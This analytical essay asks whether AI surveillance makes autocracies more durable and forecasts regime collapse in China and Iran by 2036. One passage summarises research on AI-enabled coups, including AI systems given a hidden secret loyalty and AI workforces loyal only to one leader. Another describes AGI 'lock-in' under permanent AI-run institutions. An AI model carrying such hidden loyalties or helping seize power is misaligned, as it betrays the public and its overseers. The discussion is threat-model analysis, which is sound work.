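A system that rates people by how dangerous they are needs a cut-off. If the police set it low, they flag and anger many innocent people, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

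In their example, one citizen in 10,000 is a genuine threat and the system is 99 per cent accurate. Among a million people, it catches 99 of the 100 real threats. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or 9,999 innocent people, about 100 for each real threat. In a country of China's size, it would wrongly flag 14 million people.

The number of false alarms depends on the error rate, which the police can lower by building a better system or by checking each flagged person a second time. Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" is therefore wrong as it stands.

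| System, applied to a million people | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| One check, 99.9% accurate | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A second 99% check that clears only 80% of the innocent | 98 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Two unrelated checks, each 99% accurate | 98 | 100 | 1 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the fourth, because the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. Someone who lives next to a dissident will look suspicious in both location data and phone records. The second check still cuts false alarms by four-fifths. That check used to require an officer to read the person's messages, and Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly say that human review becomes a bottleneck. Language models can now do much of that reading.

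The police can also start from a list of past protesters. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, summarises a study which found that Russian police had used the Moscow metro's face-recognition payment system to identify people from earlier protests and arrest them before planned ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 past protesters intend to go to the next march. A 99 per cent accurate system would correctly flag 990 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at this kind of work, where the state already has a suspect.

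Their other two arguments are stronger. The first is that people adapt. Hong Kong protesters used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and people under surveillance learn to use coded language or leave their phones at home. This makes old data a poor guide to new behaviour. But people who leave their phones at home also find it harder to organise. The second is that local officials and vendors distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

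A further limit comes from Kuran's threshold model. Most of the people who marched in Leipzig in October 1989 joined only when it began to look safe, so even a perfect system for finding dissidents would not have flagged them that summer. Estimating how many people would follow the known opponents takes a different kind of system, and nobody can train one without many past uprisings to learn from.

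### The health codes and the protests of 2022

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's health code system. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop them from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. Errors sent some people into quarantine with no workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

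In October 2022 someone hung banners attacking the "dictator" from Beijing's Sitong Bridge. In November crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which left the censors no forbidden words to remove. The government lifted most of its Covid restrictions on 7 December, and the police detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for this cycle, in which the state tightens control until it provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosens it.

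The episode shows that a rigid automated system can create grievances nationwide, and that cameras did not prevent protests in several cities at once. It is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma, because the health codes were meant to find infections, the Henan officials deliberately abused the system, and many people were protesting lockdowns that would have angered them without any app. AI helped cause the unrest, but the Party gave up the policy and the regime did not come close to falling.

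### Who carries out the orders

Someone still has to arrest the people the software identifies. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because a ruler's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. The collapses in East Germany and Syria fit this argument well, and so does the Iranian regime's survival in January 2026, when the Revolutionary Guards fired on the crowds.

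Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to become much more capable. He argues that today's autocracies depend on people to carry out orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He worries that AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limits. Truex quotes this passage in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*

Machines cannot yet replace riot police. General-purpose AI models can now steer humanoid robots in simulation, which is far from controlling a hostile crowd. But AI is improving fast enough that a ten-year forecast should allow for machines that could do some of riot police's work.

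If machines could replace soldiers, the effect would depend on why repression failed. In Moscow, Tunis, Cairo and Damascus, soldiers refused to fight or deserted, so machines might have made a difference. In Leipzig and in the Shah's Iran, enough men were willing to shoot for most of the crisis, but nobody at the top would give a clear order, which robots would also have needed.

Even in the first group, it matters who would have controlled the machines. Egypt's generals abandoned Mubarak together, and they would have commanded any robots the army owned. Automation lets a ruler do without conscripts long before it lets him do without commanders. It would have helped Assad more than Mubarak, because Assad's conscripts went home before most of his generals gave up.

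A ruler with automated forces would need the loyalty of fewer people. About 8,000 men stood ready in Leipzig. If a few hundred operators could do the same work, the ruler could choose them carefully, pay them well and watch them closely, much as the Kims do with their Guard Command. But an operator who changed sides could take a large force with him.

### Coups and splits in the elite

Dictators have usually chosen loyal subordinates over capable ones, because capable ones are better placed to overthrow them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes how AI could free them from that choice, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them. He set out both possibilities with the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *Foreign Affairs*.

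China has tried using AI to monitor its officials. Its Zero Trust system compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the officials it was monitoring. A ruler can have a tool that works and be unable to keep using it, at least while he still needs the officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is more worried, because AI tools can merge records from separate systems and let leaders identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa writes mainly about the danger to democracies, where civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't see everything they do. In a dictatorship, the same tools would make it riskier for officials to plot against the ruler.

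A ruler who replaces officials with AI has a new group to fear, the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems and whose work the ruler can't judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that came to choose emperors. They could delay a warning by a few hours or disable a recognition system on the day of a coup. Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for all customers until the end of the month. A regime that runs on rented AI depends on a foreign patron, and the experience of East Germany and Syria suggests that a regime is most exposed when its patron supplies its means of defence.

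AI could also make coups easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that advanced AI could remove this requirement. They describe three dangers:

- A leader could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to him.
- Someone could hide a secret loyalty in AI systems that the government or army later adopts.
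- A small group could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Much of their concern is with democracies, where a coup creates a new autocracy instead of ending an old one. But the second and third dangers apply to any regime that hands its security to software. A party leader could also use the first to push his own party aside. He would stay in office, but this could count as a collapse under the rules of Geddes and colleagues if leaders no longer came from the party.

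Suppose AI halved the yearly risk from protest, which would subtract about 0.45 percentage points, and tripled the risk from coups, which would add 0.6. By this rough calculation, the base rate would rise slightly, making the average regime more likely to fall. Even after tripling, coups would be only about half as frequent as they were before 2001.

### Elections and states still becoming authoritarian

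*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, Peace Research Institute Oslo, 2026) argues that AI matters most in countries still becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy ready-made face recognition and "safe city" platforms. Sri Lanka, the Philippines, Indonesia and Myanmar's military government have shown interest in them.

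Carrozza and colleagues give no measurements of this effect. Their evidence that recorded dissent in China kept rising has become harder to interpret since the count fell in 2026 under tighter censorship. Pei's work on informants suggests the opposite, because software that needs a large party organisation behind it would be less useful in Colombo than in Beijing. Both could be right if what matters is how much a government improves on what it had before, since a weak police force may gain more from a mediocre tool than a strong one does from an excellent tool.

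Elections give another reason to take the PRIO argument seriously. Autocracies had about an 18 per cent risk of collapse in election years and 3.5 per cent in other years. A regime that holds elections every five years therefore has an average annual risk of 6.4 per cent. If AI helped it cut the election-year risk by a quarter, the average would fall to 5.5 per cent. China has no national election that its regime could lose, so its risk would not fall in this way.

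It is uncertain whether AI would help rulers win. In Truex's interview, Jennifer Pan of Stanford University doubts that chatbots will change voters' minds in real campaigns as they have in experiments, because all the parties have the same tools and voters have limited attention. Molly Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, sees more danger in people turning to a few chatbots for their information, because a government can control a few companies more easily than millions of social media users. China blocks ChatGPT and requires domestic models to censor. Pan recalls asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting a section of the Great Wall, and says the whole conversation vanished when it reached Mao Zedong.

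Rulers who face real elections usually have less control over the internet than China's rulers do. They may gain more from using surveillance to find and harass opposition organisers before the campaign than from trying to persuade voters.

### War, economic failure and what rulers know

AI offers little general protection against invasion or insurgency, because it helps whichever side has the better systems. China may become harder to attack, while a poorer autocracy that has to rent its AI may become more vulnerable, especially to the country it rents from.

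Economic failure threatens a regime mainly when the ruler can no longer pay the people who defend him. Automation could reduce that payroll. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to hand over half of its federal government operations to AI agents within two years, according to Gunitsky. A government with fewer salaries to pay could survive a deeper slump. But it would also have many unemployed former officials, and its AI systems would still need imported chips and reliable electricity. Cuba, for example, cannot reliably supply electricity now.

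AI could also lead rulers into worse decisions. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in "Spirals of Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that democracies have elections and a free press to correct their mistakes, while an autocrat's algorithms learn from data distorted by fearful citizens and self-interested officials. The results can look objective while confirming what the ruler already believes. Roberts describes a related problem that the political scientist Eddie Yang has studied. A model trained on censored text has seen few examples of forbidden opinions, so it may fail to recognise them when people suddenly start to voice them in a crisis.

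These are good reasons to expect policy mistakes, such as a lockdown that lasts too long or a war that goes badly. They are weaker reasons to expect rulers to know less than they did before AI, because officials already distorted their reports. Payment records and satellite images are harder to falsify than a county official's statistics, and Zero Trust lost its political support because it found things officials wanted to hide. The outcome probably depends on whether the ruler uses AI to check his officials or lets them supply its data.

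### Could a regime become permanent?

The most extreme claim is that advanced AI could simultaneously close off every way that regimes fall. The American economist Bryan Caplan raised an early version of this worry in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He observed that totalitarian regimes had usually changed because a new leader lost faith in the system, as in the Soviet Union, and that leaders could see richer and freer countries next door. A technology that solved the problem of succession would remove the first weakness, and a world government would remove the second by leaving no neighbours for comparison.

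*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how AI might close off the ways regimes fall. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. A ruling institution could store its goals digitally, in many copies, so that they would survive any leader's death. It could give every job its survival depended on to AI systems trained to pursue those goals. To stop the systems' aims from drifting, it could reset them regularly, test them and take a majority vote among copies. In principle, such an institution could last for millions of years.

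Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution would be feasible, but they don't claim that it is likely. It would require a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals, which they say nobody has yet found. It would also need the backing of most of the world's economic and military powers, because otherwise a rival could destroy it. No government today is close to that position.

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07 per cent, less than a fiftieth of the recent average. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 25 per cent if the world came under a single government and 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall.

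## A worked forecast for China and Iran

This section forecasts whether the ruling group in Beijing or Tehran will lose power to a different group by December 2036. At the recent collapse rate of 3.8 per cent a year, an average autocracy has a 32 per cent chance of falling within ten years. The Chinese Communist Party and the Islamic Republic are both much older than the average autocracy, and a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give their age.

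### What a regime's age implies

The simplest way to forecast from age alone is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If an event could have happened in each of *n* years and did happen in *s* of them, the rule puts the chance that it happens next year at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

A regime still in power has never collapsed, so *s* is 0 and the chance is 1/(*n* + 2). The Chinese regime has lasted 77 full years, which gives 1/79, or about 1.3 per cent. Geddes and colleagues count Iran as one regime since 1979, under both Khomeini and Ali Khamenei. It has lasted 47 full years, which gives 1/49, or about 2 per cent.

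The rule starts by treating every yearly risk of collapse from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. A regime with a 10 per cent yearly risk would have almost no chance of lasting 77 years, as China's has, so a long record makes high risks very unlikely. Each further year of survival lowers the estimate slightly. For a regime that has lasted *n* years, the chance of collapse within the next ten is 10/(*n* + 11), which gives 11 per cent for China and 17 per cent for Iran.

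The starting assumption is easy to criticise because it gives a brand-new regime an even chance of falling in its first year. A spread of risks averaging 3.8 per cent a year gives lower answers, 9 per cent for China and 12 per cent for Iran. The earlier example, with half of all regimes at 1.6 per cent a year and half at 6, gives 16 and 18 per cent. In that example, fewer than one in a hundred of the regimes at 6 per cent would reach the age of 77, so China almost certainly belongs to the 1.6 per cent half.

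Klimm's analysis of democracy scores suggested that the risk of collapse does not depend on the past, in which case a regime's age would not help a forecaster. But Klimm's tests could easily have missed a modest effect of age. A model that includes one more year of history has to estimate 8,820 probabilities instead of 420, from about 17,000 country-years, and the tests penalise each extra probability.

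### How much the comparison group matters

| Comparison group | Yearly rate | Collapse within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All autocracies, 1946–2010 | 4.9% | 39% |
| All autocracies, 2001–2017 | 3.8% | 32% |
| Iran, by its own age | 2.0%, then falling | 17% |
| The more durable half of autocracies | 1.6% | 15% |
| China, by its own age | 1.3%, then falling | 11% |
| Fourteen communist governments | 1.2% | 11% |
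| Full autocracies becoming democracies | 1.0% | 10% |

The fourteen communist governments are the nine in Europe that fell around 1990 and the five that still govern China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam. Together they account for nine collapses in about 770 regime-years. The rate is rough because the nine collapses were closely linked and the list leaves out short-lived governments such as Afghanistan's. The last row converts Klimm's median of 69 years into a yearly rate. That rate is too low for collapse because it covers only moves to democracy.

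Few news events change a forecast as much as the choice between these rows does. By the earlier rough calculation, a 5 per cent fall in output raises that year's risk by about a quarter, which adds less than one percentage point to a ten-year forecast. A leader's death in office adds perhaps five points. Comparing China with other long-lived communist governments instead of all autocracies lowers the forecast by 21 points.

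### Adjusting for type, origin, succession and war

The adjustments below start from 3.8 per cent a year. Their sizes are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones.

China has no contested national elections, which account for 23 per cent of collapses, and party regimes fall less often than military ones. Iran is harder to classify, because clerics choose the supreme leader, voters choose a president from approved candidates and the Revolutionary Guards hold much of the power. It seems fair to cut the estimate for China by two-fifths on the basis of regime type, and to leave Iran's unchanged.

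**Origin and age.** Both regimes came from revolutions and have lasted a long time. Revolutionary regimes often last, so reducing the estimated risk of collapse once for origin and again for age would count much of the same evidence twice. A single halving covers both. The case for halving is weaker in China because its founders are dead, but the Party has ruled for thirty years longer than the Islamic Republic.

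**Succession.** By December 2024, seventy people had answered Metaculus' *When will Xi Jinping leave power in China?* They gave him a one-in-four chance of leaving by May 2026 and a three-in-four chance of leaving by August 2034. Because he is still in office, the same forecast now implies about a two-in-three chance that he leaves by August 2034, and perhaps three in four by the end of 2036. Blanchette's *After Xi* argues that Xi has dismantled the power-sharing norms that had developed since the 1980s. But the Party survived Mao's death with norms at least as weak. If Xi's departure would add four percentage points to the risk of collapse, a three-in-four chance that he leaves adds three.

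Iran's regime has already survived its succession. The remaining danger is that the Revolutionary Guards openly push the clerics aside, which would count as a collapse. A reasonable guess is a one in ten chance of collapse over the decade.

**War.** The 3.8 per cent rate leaves out foreign invasions, so an analyst has to add that risk separately. For China, a one-in-twenty chance of losing a major war and a one-in-four chance that defeat would end Party rule add about one percentage point. Iran is still at war. On 24 November, Polymarket traders gave an 83.5 per cent chance that the United States would pause its strikes for 14 days by the end of the year (Mann 2026, *Iran Strike-Pause Odds Rise to 83.5%*). Given the war, the blockade and a third wave of protests, Iran's risk might be 10 per cent in 2027 and 5 per cent in 2028, before returning to 1.9 per cent a year.

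| Chance of collapse by December 2036, after each step | China | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rate for all autocracies | 32% | 32% |
| Type | 21% | 32% |
| Origin and age | 11% | 17% |
| Succession | 14% | 26% |
| War | 15% | 34% |

The final forecast for Iran is close to the starting estimate, but much more of the risk now falls in the next two years. The reduction for the regime's origin and age changes both countries' forecasts more than any other adjustment. Without it, the forecasts would be 24 per cent for China and 44 per cent for Iran.

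### What surveillance could change

The evidence on digital repression comes from autocracies in general, so it is easiest to apply to the 32 per cent starting point.

| Assumption about surveillance | Yearly rate | Collapse within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| It has no effect on survival | 3.8% | 32% |
| It prevents every collapse by protest | 2.9% | 26% |
| It works as well as the comparison between regimes suggests | 2.5% | 22% |
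| It prevents every collapse by protest or election | 2.1% | 19% |
| It prevents every collapse by protest, but coups triple | 3.6% | 31% |

The 2.5 per cent rate depends on a weakly supported 1.3-point reduction, which comes from Frantz and colleagues' comparison between regimes. The estimated reduction grew from about one point to nearly two over the period they studied. If the reduction were two points, the ten-year risk would be about 17 per cent.

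One row combines protests and elections because the two often occur together, as in Guinea in 2010. A government that could stop the protests might never have to hold the election.

Closing one route may also make another more likely. If crowds can no longer bring down the government, officers who want it gone have more reason to plot, and a ruler who no longer fears crowds may treat his officers worse. The last row of the table shows how quickly that could cancel the gain.

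Suppose a forecaster gives half the weight to no effect, 20 per cent to the comparison between regimes, 15 per cent to an end of collapses by protest, and 5 per cent to an end of collapses by protest and election. The remaining 10 per cent goes to a case in which AI halves the risk from protest and triples the risk from coups, which gives a 34 per cent chance of collapse. The weighted average is about 29 per cent, which is equivalent to lowering the yearly rate from 3.8 to 3.3 per cent. Someone who expects machines to replace riot police soon could put half the weight on the 19 per cent case and still get about 24 per cent.

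For China and Iran, the adjustment should probably be smaller still. Both were among the twenty heaviest users of digital repression between 2000 and 2017, so their records of survival already reflect whatever protection it gave them. If the effect on protest that Frantz and colleagues measured carried through to collapses, it would lower either forecast by less than a percentage point. If AI prevented every collapse caused by protest, China's risk would fall from 15 to about 10 per cent and Iran's from 34 to about 27.

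### How long a real change would take to detect

Suppose surveillance really has cut the yearly collapse rate from 3.8 to 2.5 per cent. To find out, researchers would count collapses and test whether there were too few for the old rate. They would want at most a 5 per cent chance of announcing a fall that had not happened, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing one that had. That second figure is the test's power. If *p* is the old rate and *q* the new one, the number of regime-years they need is

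[(1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*p* − *q*)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The answer is about 1,200 regime-years. Over that many regime-years, the old rate would produce 46 collapses on average and the new one 30, and the researchers would conclude that the risk had fallen if they counted 34 or fewer. The world has about 63 autocracies, so the count would take about 19 years. If it began in January 2027, it would end in 2045, nine years after the forecasts for China and Iran expire.

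This calculation is optimistic because it treats the old rate of 3.8 per cent as known, when it is an estimate from 41 collapses in about 1,080 regime-years. Once the test allows for that uncertainty, no amount of new data can raise its power above about 72 per cent. Waves of collapse like the one in 2011 are a further problem because a few linked events can look like a change in the underlying risk.

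### What should move the forecasts sooner

Protests are common enough that an effect could show up earlier. About 58 per cent of dictatorships face at least one protest in a given year, and the same kind of test could detect a fall in that share to 48 per cent after about 150 regime-years, or two and a half years. However, censorship can distort the count, and the result would be only weak evidence about collapses.

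For a single country, the useful signs concern people who can end the regime. If the risk of collapse is 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9. If leaders then hesitate to order force, and such hesitation is five times as likely in a crisis that ends in collapse as in one that does not, the odds rise to 5 to 9, a risk of 36 per cent. The factor of five is a guess, but it is large enough that an analyst should update the forecast without waiting for the next annual review.

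The Middle East Institute observed that many analysts predicted the Iranian regime's imminent collapse early in the mass protests of 2026, then stressed its durability once the state had terrorised people off the streets. Both reactions went too far. The protests showed that many Iranians wanted the regime gone, and the massacre showed that its forces would still shoot protesters. Neither showed whether those forces would do so after another year of blockade, which depends partly on whether the government can still pay them.

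The institute also points out that many of the Shah's officials found refuge in the West, while officials of the Islamic Republic have nowhere to go. Data from Geddes and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Among dictators who lost power when their regimes fell, those whose countries became democracies were more than twice as likely to escape exile, prison and death as those whose regimes were replaced by another autocracy. An offer of safe exile that senior Guards found credible would therefore be a better reason to raise the forecast for Iran than another fall in the rial.

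China's scheduled test is the Party congress in autumn 2027. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the congress selects a Central Committee, which meets immediately afterwards to choose the Politburo and the general secretary. If the new leadership includes a civilian heir with a post on the Central Military Commission, the three points for succession should fall by about half. If Xi takes a fourth term without such an heir, they should rise slightly, because he will be older when succession next comes up.

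### How the forecasts compare with the odds

| Date of odds | Platform | Event | Odds | Collapse at 3.8% a year over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Metaculus | The Chinese Communist Party loses control before 2100 | 75% | 95% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | Iran's government loses power before 2027 | 5% | 4% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | Freedom House rates China Free before 2030 | 11% | 13% |
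| 4 May 2026 | Polymarket | Iran's regime falls before 2027 | 19% | 3% |
| 9 May 2026 | Manifold | Iran's regime falls before the end of 2027 | 19% | 6% |

The November 2025 figure comes from a Metaculus page by the user exmateriae (2025). Forecasters were close to the base rate then, six weeks before the bazaar protests began.

The two prices from May 2026 are hard to reconcile. Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* records a Polymarket price of 19 per cent for the rest of 2026. Five days later, traders in Manifold's *Will Iran's regime fall before end of 2027?* gave the same odds through the end of 2027. Manifold's traders use play money, so they lose little by being wrong. The Polymarket price falls between the 55 per cent that Arab News reported for February and the 13 per cent it reported for June, which suggests that the contract in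 that report ended in 2026, not 2027.

In May, Manifold's price implied a 19 per cent chance that Iran's regime would fall by the end of 2027. The regime has survived the seven months since, which leaves a chance of about 13 per cent if the risk is constant. That is a little above the 10 per cent used here for 2027, even though Manifold's rules are stricter and require a fundamentally different system to replace the Islamic Republic. A takeover by the Guards behind a clerical figurehead would probably not count under those rules. Excluding such a takeover lowers the ten-year forecast for Iran from 34 per cent to 27.

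Longer-range forecasts have been very unstable. Metaculus' *Will Iran attack US sites in Iraq before August 2025?* (2025) paired that question with the date when Iran would cease to be an Islamic Republic. In June 2025 the median date was July 2031, but by November Metaculus showed March 2048. One date may assume an attack and the other no attack, but a raid on American bases in Iraq could hardly justify a gap of nearly 17 years.

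Odds are scarcer for China than for Iran. In Metaculus' *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government*, 24 forecasters gave the Party a 25 per cent chance of governing without a break until 2100. If the risk of losing power is constant, that implies 1.8 per cent a year, or 17 per cent over ten years, close to the 15 per cent reached here. The forecasters' range of 9 to 41 per cent corresponds to ten-year risks of 27 to 11 per cent. Laplace's rule would have given the Party an even chance of governing until 2100.

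Manifold's *Will China become democratic before 2030?* put the probability at 11 per cent, which is much too high, because China is nowhere near a Free rating and even a collapse might only replace one autocracy with another. Only nine people had traded in that market, and anyone betting against it would have waited more than three years for a small profit.
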